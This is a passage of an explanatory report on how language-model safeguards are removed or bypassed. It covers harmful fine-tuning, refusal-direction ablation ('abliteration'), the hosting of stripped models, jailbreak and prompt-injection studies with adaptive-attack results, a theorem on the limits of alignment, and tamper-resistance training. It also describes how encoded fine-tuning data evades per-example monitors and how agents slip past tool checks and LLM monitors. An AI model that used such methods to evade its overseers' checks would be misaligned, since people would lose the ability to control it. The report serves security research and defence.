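Each of these scores is the highest of up to 360 tries, so it is partly luck. But the same undefended models averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious attacks, so the finding does not depend on one lucky combination. The choice of judge matters more. With a different automatic judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76 instead of 0.85. The scores also include any weakness a model had before it was attacked, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 at that point.

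The most damaging attack overall trained the model to comply with a particular style of jailbreak prompt. It scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it adjusted all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead. An attacker therefore gains little from using the more sophisticated attack or from adjusting all the weights.

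The results are mixed on whether more training after pretraining makes a model harder to attack. The post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat more resistant than their base versions, but the post-trained Llama 3 models mostly did worse than theirs. After an attack, the base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave higher-quality harmful answers, apparently because they were better at answering in general.

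In a smaller test, two larger models were no safer. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights, on 64 harmful examples. It scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 after fine-tuning on the same data. The benchmark did not cover the much larger open-weight models available.

Attackers can succeed with even less data. Microsoft (2026) found that training on a single, fairly mild prompt, with no example answer, was enough to make 15 open-weight models more permissive, including on kinds of harm that the prompt did not mention. The company adds that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments. That is fair, since most users never fine-tune a model, but the point applies only to those users.

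The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI place a provider's duties on people who modify a model only if the modification is significant. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that it falls below any threshold for significance, although it may be the most dangerous change anyone makes.

### What providers of fine-tuning services check

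A company that sells fine-tuning can see the customer's data, runs the training itself, and can withhold the resulting model. Qi and colleagues tested three ways of using this position, all on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Mixing refusals into the customer's data lowered the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning, but it stayed well above the original model's. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten safe examples to the ten "obedience" examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%.

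Screening the data was less reliable. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the answers, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 examples. But none of the screens the researchers tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the "obedience" examples, and harmless data such as Alpaca contains nothing for a screen to flag.

Testing the finished model can also miss the damage, though it seems the soundest check because it does not depend on how the damage came about. Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test instructions, not far from the untouched model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the phrase was included. Karger and Schell's password trap door in Multics had exposed the same weakness in testing.

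Providers later adopted both screening and testing. OpenAI describes in its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, how it tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. It also rejects datasets with too many examples that break its policies. It accepts datasets as small as ten examples, the number Qi and colleagues used. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its Azure cloud, also stops a job if it finds seriously harmful content in the data, and evaluates the resulting model before the customer can deploy it.

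### Why checking one example at a time cannot suffice

Davies and colleagues argue that better screens of this kind will not solve the problem. They call a check "pointwise" if it tests whether a single training example, or a single conversation with the finished model, is harmful or suspicious on its own.

The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that providers allow harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify or translate it. Moderators and researchers need this, and OpenAI's published rules permitted it. The second is that a model can reply to the same harmless request in several equally natural ways. An attacker can then train the model so that its choice among these replies carries information about the harmful text. Because an honest customer might have had any one of these exchanges, a check that examines each exchange separately can't reject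 the attacker's without also rejecting those of honest customers.

The researchers tested the attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and the screening let the training data through. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 98.4% of 61 new multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives and all 39 questions about copyright violation. They then built two stricter monitors, one looking for policy violations and one for anything odd. With both monitors in place, one version of the attack still scored 96.7% on the explosives questions and 100% on the copyright questions, and another scored 82.0% and 87.2%. The monitors blocked about two thirds to three quarters of the exchanges in older attacks that hid harmful content in a code. The new attacks also mostly worked when the training data contained no harmful text, with scores between 69.2% and 98.4% before any monitoring.

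The argument holds under the two assumptions, but the attacker gains only a little. A choice among four options carries two bits of information. The attacker has to write the options first, and also needs similar questions with known answers for the training data. Davies and colleagues sketched a way to get free-form answers but did not test it, and they do not consider their attack the most practical one.

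The argument does not apply to checks that look at many exchanges together, since a pattern may be visible across a thousand examples but not in any single one. Such checks take a lot of resources and raise more false alarms, and the attacker can make the pattern harder to detect. In a further test, GPT-4o mini learned up to nine different phrasings for each answer with little loss of accuracy.

### Fine-tuning services at the end of 2026

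The largest change since these studies is that OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions means 14 January 2027. The company does not mention misuse as a reason in its timeline.

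According to the software company Tessl, business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. The closure also doesn't affect open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them or edit the refusals out of the weights directly without a provider.

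## Refusal removed by a direct edit of the weights

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one feature of each model's internal state. After they edited the weights so that this feature no longer appeared, the models answered many of the harmful requests they had previously refused and were otherwise almost as capable as before. The edit, which its users call "abliteration", needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

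### A direction in activation space

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from the text and the weights, change with every prompt. For every token, each layer produces a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. This list specifies a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, much as latitude and longitude specify a point on a map.

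A direction in this space is like a compass direction on the map, and every point has a position along it. That position can depend on several numbers in the list, just as a town's position along north-east depends on both its latitude and its longitude. Earlier researchers had found directions along which activations vary with the sentiment, truth or topic of a text.

For each model, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that separated activations for harmful instructions from those for harmless ones. They then tested whether the model used this direction. When they set each activation's component along it to zero, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer. When they pushed activations along the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous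 and potentially harmful". Together, these results are good evidence that the direction controls refusal and does not merely accompany it.

### What the edit cost

The 13 models had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights and came from five families. Removing refusal permanently from a 70-billion-weight model took less than $5 of computing. The researchers compared the original and edited models on standard tests, with these results for the largest model in each family:

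| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science questions (ARC) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. On the first three tests they are small, and some are positive and some negative. Only the TruthfulQA score fell consistently, perhaps because the test asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

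The edit's effect depended on the model and the system prompt. On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% when given Meta's system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, and 79.9% without it. Qwen models complied with roughly three quarters or more either way. The system prompt therefore gave Llama 2 some protection that the edit did not remove, but anyone who holds the weights can leave it out.

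A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still carry them out badly. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which a similar edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The edit gives an attacker access to what the model could already do, which may not be much if the model is weak.

Arditi and colleagues call their result more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction. They tested no closed models. They also don't know what the direction represents, and it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

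### A check in memory that its users can write to

This result is compatible with the copied-weights experiments by Zong and colleagues, which found no self-contained refusal module, because those experiments concern weights and this result concerns activations. Many weights in many layers help produce the refusal signal, so nobody can remove the safeguard by cutting out one block of the file. But the combined output of those weights lies largely along one direction, which a person who can run the model and read its activations can find.

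Refusal is hard to protect because it is distinct enough for an attacker to remove with little damage to the rest of the model, and because the developer cannot store it separately or control who changes it.

Suppose Multics had kept its access lists and checking code in a segment that ordinary users could write to. O'Hara, the engineer barred from the salary file, could then have overwritten the check with an ordinary instruction, without needing an old gate or a hardware fault. The only obstacle would have been finding the check among thousands of lines of code. Arditi and colleagues showed that in a language model, finding what to overwrite is not hard.

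In Multics, the processor's ring check would have stopped that instruction, but the holder of an open-weight model also controls the processor. The Q-32 in Santa Monica is the closer parallel because its hardware had no such check.

### Several directions, one control

If refusal depended on many directions, an attacker would have more to find and would do more damage to the model by removing them. Later research has found a more complicated structure than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "cones" of directions, in which every mixture of the basic directions also strengthens refusal. All the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions.

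Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, separated refusals by their reason, such as crime, hate speech, missing information, or a request for something the model cannot do. They calculated a direction for each of 11 categories, and most pairs were only moderately similar, with a few almost unrelated. But pushing activations along any of the 11 made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportion for every direction. The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than how often.

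Removing refusal directions gave less uniform results. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the model still refused about 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. The remaining refusals do little to prevent criminal misuse, since they cover requests such as vague questions. Erasing a single direction calculated from all 11 categories together suppressed refusals broadly.

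Another complication is that a model may represent harm and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues in which models still represented a request as harmful when a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal.

Newer models might still be harder to edit, as the developer of one editing method has said. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer open models, using 972 harmful prompts and the same nominal search budget for each. After edits that remove a direction, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than its predecessor and 37 points more. After a different kind of edit that does not look for a direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Whether the newer model was harder to edit depended on the pair and the method, and for the Gemma pair also on which prompts Young counted.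 An attacker who kept trying beyond the fixed budget might do better.

### Defences that spread or hide the signal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because ordinary refusals are short and alike. They fine-tuned three small models on longer refusals that introduce the topic, refuse, and then explain why. After the edit, the original models refused between 13.6% and 20.7% of harmful questions, while the fine-tuned models refused between 90.9% and 96.7%.

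Retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about one point at most. The attacker's edit then lowered the retrained Llama 2's score by nearly five more points and made about a tenth of its answers incoherent. The edit did more damage because refusal was no longer so separate from the rest of the model. However, the researchers tried only the standard edit, not one designed for their models.

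Other defences try to mislead the attacker's search. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that plants a false signal for the attacker to remove. According to Young, this cut the success rate of one automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguised the signal with random substitutes. After the edit, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate was only 2.16 points higher than an undefended copy's. Gemma 2 9B's was 14.70 points higher, but the model lost more ability and produced harmful output about as often.

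In *INSEP*, a J.P. Morgan study, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retested six published defences and tested a new one on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Four of their five attacks edited the weights, and the fifth supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The new defence, also called INSEP, retrains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, while further training terms preserve its refusals and normal answers.

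They also changed how such defences are scored. A model that replies with gibberish produces little harm, so a test that measures only harm will rate it as safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiplied three quantities:

score = (1 − harm) × quality × knowledge retained.

Harm is the average over the five attacks. Quality is the lowest of three shares: coherent answers, answers that address the question, and harmless prompts that the model does not refuse. Knowledge retained is the MMLU score as a fraction of the original model's. For Qwen2.5-7B the results include:

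| Defence | Harm | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Truong's aliases | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

ART and ReFAT both train a model to keep refusing when the direction is missing. According to Young, ReFAT-style training had cut the edit's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it left the model worse off than no defence. The model with the aliases had the lowest harm in the table, but nearly half of its answers missed the question or made no sense. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended version on at least one of the eight models.

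Brugere and colleagues ran the older defences with their published settings, and the best of them came closer to INSEP after tuning. INSEP is the strongest result so far against edits of this kind. But its developers did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model, and they excluded harmful fine-tuning, which needs no direction. They describe INSEP as increasing the effort an attack requires, which makes it tamper-resistant at best. A defence against one of these attacks also does not necessarily protect against the other. In tests that Young summarises, edits still succeeded 79–98% of the time on models hardened against fine-tuning.

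### Thousands of stripped models

Few people need to make the edit themselves, because others publish the edited models. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the AI publication Transformer in November 2026, reported that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

Other counts differ because they use different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses, found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on the site. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 related repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models and 8,164 were compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Both studies' totals also include models that people stripped by fine-tuning.

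Until late 2025, people who wanted to edit out refusals had to understand a model's internals. A free tool then reduced the work to one command, which raised the average number of new originals from about 89 a month to about 338. In the first quarter of 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications built on stripped models. It classed a quarter of these as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with general chatbots the largest group.

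Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals does not necessarily break that rule. In early October the company took down one advertised for offensive hacking but left similar ones up, and it did not tell Stokel-Walker why. Takedowns have a limited effect because other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often under separate accounts and sometimes on other sites, so copies remain available after the original is removed.

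Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that releasing weights is irreversible. They think takedowns are a significant barrier to casual misusers but not to determined ones, and consider it uncertain how well tamper-resistant training works against real attackers. Their point that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards is true, but less reassuring now that users can download a model with the safeguards already removed.

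Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals and misuse of the models then available carried relatively low risk. The first reason still holds, but the second has weakened as open models have improved. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattack programs on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and when they removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 the same month and rated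 it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Stokel-Walker found copies of it on Hugging Face with the restrictions removed, and Arditi, when asked about such models, reported feeling "a bit torn."

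## Jailbreak prompts: safety behaviour defeated with the weights unchanged

People who can reach a hosted model only through a chat window cannot alter its weights, but they can still get forbidden answers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an AI system refused a dangerous request. The testers then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts, and the system eventually produced a step-by-step recipe for a lethal mixture.

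Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They are also bypasses in the classical security sense, because the weights are identical before and after a jailbreak and the next customer meets the same refusals. Similarly, if O'Hara reads a copy of the salary file in last night's backup, the access list still bars O'Hara from the file itself.

### One input for rules, requests and hostile text

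Multics kept the checking code, the access list and O'Hara's request in separate places, so the request could name a file but could not add a line to the list. A chat model instead receives the provider's written instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and any web page it has fetched as one sequence of tokens, x, and the refusal probability B(x) depends on the whole sequence. The user writes part of x, sometimes most of it, and can therefore change the probability of refusal.

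Hostile text that gets past the refusal behaviour trained into the weights is a bypass, while text that overrides the provider's written instructions is closer to tampering, because the protection mechanism relies on those instructions as data. The model's own words are also such data, because the opening of a reply is input for the rest of it. This is why supplying a compliant opening worked so well against Llama 2.

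A jailbreak normally ends with the conversation, unlike fine-tuning, but its effects can last longer in agents that save notes or sessions. Li and colleagues report that text an agent writes into its persistent notes returns to it as instructions in later sessions. All three coding agents they tested also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user. An attacker who gets text into either place can influence the agent for weeks without changing the weights.

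### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of the many defences developers have tried for making models resist hostile text. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten target prompt injection, in which someone else hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for the user.

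Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after replaying a fixed list of old attacks or running a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their programs proposed hostile text, scored the result, kept the promising versions and tried again. One program used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per target. Another trained the attacking model on its successes.

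The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the task hidden in the text it reads. For seven of the eight, the table compares the adaptive search with AgentDojo's standard attack, which is the same for every defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: standard → adaptive |
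|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

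Judged by the standard attack alone, GPT-5 Mini would have seemed to need no defence. It held out better than Gemini, and some defences helped it, but the search ran only once for each target and its results vary a good deal between runs. The researchers expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

The five defences outside the table did no better. MetaSecAlign, the eighth defence tested on AgentDojo, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The attack on StruQ, a similar method, succeeded in every case. Data Sentinel tests incoming text with a hidden key, and its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The new attack got past it and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as accurately as it did with no defence.

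The two jailbreak defences are the most relevant to refusals. RPO adds an optimised passage to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers changes the weights through further training. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attackers succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

The researchers think training failed because the developers used a fixed set of known attacks. Work on image recognition had already shown that this does not protect against new attacks. It had also shown that only generating new attacks during training gives meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack generated. Stricter filters would also reject honest notices, because many of the successful attack texts read like ordinary office notices. Two of the filters were already too strict for practical use. Gemini completed 39% of its normal tasks with either Protect AI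 or PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without them.

People were better attackers than the programs. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search broke 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best single contestant to try all 29 broke 75%. Most submissions failed. In the challenges on three of the defences, between 0.2% and 1.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked.

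Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and knowledge of the design, as cryptographers do, and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. In some tests the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which a provider need not reveal. They argue that a defence gives no real security if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors. That is the right standard for a cipher, but a provider deciding whether a safeguard is worth having also needs to know how much the attack costs.

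Their results cannot show that a defence is sound, either. Dongol (2026) makes the general point in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds. Anderson's panel had said much the same about tiger teams.

### A theorem about behaviour that training leaves behind

A mathematical argument suggests that no defence of this kind will be complete. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring back any behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove.

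They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model, before anyone has typed anything, as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved source and P₊ a well-behaved one. The weight α is the ill-behaved source's share, which safety training makes tiny. A prompt s changes the shares, and the new weight of the ill-behaved source is

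1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × (P₊(s)/P₋(s))).

Text that is much more probable under P₋, the ill-behaved source, than under P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋. Suppose, for illustration, that α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 20 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. After four sentences the combined factor is 20⁴, or 160,000, and P₋ has about 14% of the weight. Its share rises to about 76% after five sentences and 98% after six.

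The theorem needs three conditions. The weight α must be greater than zero. The average score of P₋ must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And sentences drawn from P₋ must go on favouring P₋ over P₊: the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities must exceed a fixed β for each new sentence, however long the text becomes. Then, for any ε > 0, a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

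sentences exists that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt very little. Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Meta's Llama models, on behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of two to seven sentences. If β is 5, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds about 1.4 sentences, as does generating a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one.

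Written instructions from the provider help more, because the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to their length. Refusals during a conversation also make the attack harder, since they become part of the text. In one experiment, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, then fed its sentences to the original model. The original's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, and a standard set of instructions delayed this by about one sentence.

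They also found that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger with a prompt, because it separates that behaviour more sharply from the model's other behaviour.

It seems safe to assume that α is above zero in deployed systems, because a language model gives every possible next word some probability. The condition on P₋ is harder to meet. A model that never learned a laboratory procedure might have an ill-behaved source that explains it readily but incorrectly. The theorem concerns how a model behaves and does not guarantee that it can do the forbidden task well.

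The condition on β is the most doubtful. The proof treats hostile text as evidence that more hostile text will follow, which is reasonable for a model that has only learned to continue documents. But safety training shows a model many hostile prompts followed by refusals. If the model has learned from these to answer hostile text with a refusal, such text is no longer improbable under P₊, and each sentence of it shifts the mixture weights less. There is a hint of this in the Llama experiment, where the answers after hostile prompts fell into two groups, those that showed the bad behaviour and those that were attempts to avoid it.

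The theorem also gives an attacker no method for finding the prompt. The proof draws it from P₋, which nobody can isolate inside a real model, and the experiment used a fine-tuned copy as a substitute. A user of a hosted model usually has no such copy and must search by trial and error. The theorem covers only the model itself, while providers can limit prompt length, close accounts, and run separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs.

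The theorem gives good reason to expect that more intensive refusal training will not be enough to prevent jailbreaks. It does not prove that every deployed chatbot has one, and the fact that testers keep finding them is better evidence for that.

### Rules in the prompt and confused deputies

If training cannot guarantee a refusal, a provider might write the rule into the prompt, where people can read it. But Li and colleagues argue that such a rule meets none of Anderson's requirements, because the model may not follow it, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify its effect, which depends on a neural network whose behaviour people cannot fully inspect.

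Their summary table rates models trained to rank the provider's instructions above other text slightly higher, although in the text they judge that this method also fails all three requirements. The table seems fairer, since a learned priority does stop some attacks. Verification is the harder problem, because nobody can list the cases in which the priority will hold.

Their remedy is a check outside the model. They concede that this is not enough if the check misses a route, as when an agent got around the file tool by using the command line. A monitor that is itself a language model has a further weakness, because the agent it is meant to restrain writes the text of the action it judges.

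The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar view in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares the problem with SQL injection, a familiar attack in which somebody types a database command into a website form, such as a box for a surname, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so the database never treats a surname as a command.

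A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a sentence in it telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to respect the mark, but both methods add a distinction that the model does not inherently make. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

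David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Multics had this problem when O'Hara asked the supervisor to write to an address in the password file, and solved it by checking the address against O'Hara's own permissions. David C recommends much the same rule for AI systems, taken from an exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A model that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that strangers may not use.

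Ordinary code can enforce that rule whatever the model outputs, and Dongol has given a machine-checked proof of a version of it, for agents whose plan is fixed in advance and whose monitor sits outside the model. But the rule does little against jailbreaks, because a user who wants instructions for a weapon needs no privileged tool. The harm is in the answer itself, and a list of permissions can't separate a dangerous paragraph about chemistry from a harmless one. Something has to judge the content, and so far that has been another trained model or the refusals trained into the model's own weights.

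### Safety training as one layer

The case for keeping safety training is that most people do not attack the model, and it slows down those who do. The best figures on this come from AISI, whose staff attack models with the cooperation of several leading companies. They look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

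| System and type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25, biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack |
| Leading system released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026, cyberattacks | about 6 hours |

The forty-fold improvement from ten minutes to seven hours comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. In December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The figures measure an expert's effort, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

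It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to safety training, because AISI credits better training, additional monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks together, without separating their effects. It finds that more capable models are not automatically safer. In data from a public contest, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Companies that spent more on defences had better ones.

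The figures from 2026 show no clear further gain. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including those where the model worked as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its documentation that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. The six hours for cyberattacks and the seven for biology are not directly comparable, so they do not show a decline either.

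Expert hours may also become a poor measure of what a jailbreak costs. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, attackers will pay mainly for computing and queries, and many people may be able to use one expert's work.

Layered defences still help if they limit the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training lets through one hostile prompt in 20 and a separate filter lets through one in 20 of those, so that one prompt in 400 gets past both. An attacker who can try a thousand different prompts has a 92% chance of at least one success, while an attacker whose account the provider closes after 20 has a 5% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests often succeeded within a few dozen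 queries because each failure helped them improve the next try. But a provider can also see those failures, and David C recommends logging them because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the provider has no record of failed attempts.

AISI argues that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so people will eventually get dangerous abilities from models without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and give governments and companies time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". The argument is sound, but the buffer lasts only as long as the well-defended models stay ahead of the open ones, a lead AISI put at four to eight months.

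Providers can also repair the models they host. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, and the model was available again worldwide on 1 July.

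## TAR: training a model to resist fine-tuning

Anthropic could repair Claude Fable 5 after its release because it is a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, so any protection must be in the weights at release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated attackers so that later fine-tuning will not bring back what the developer suppressed.

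TAR is meant to resist an attacker who holds the weights and can change them in any way, but has a limited attack budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update of the weights. The threat model excludes anyone who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since that person could train an unprotected model instead. It also excludes jailbreaks.

### The training loop

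The main version of TAR suppresses knowledge instead of teaching refusals. The goal is a model that does badly on expert questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks and well on everything else. The researchers measured the suppression with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that are close to weapons work but not dangerous themselves. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

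They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an ordinary safeguard, training the model so that text on the dangerous subject produced random-looking activations. This brought the score down to about the level of guessing, but fine-tuning easily undoes such a safeguard. TAR then repeated this loop 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The attacks vary from round to round.
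2. Measure how well the attacked copy now handles dangerous text.
3. Adjust the original weights, the ones the developer will release, so that the same attack would have worked less well.
4. In the same adjustment, correct for any loss of ordinary ability.

As a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

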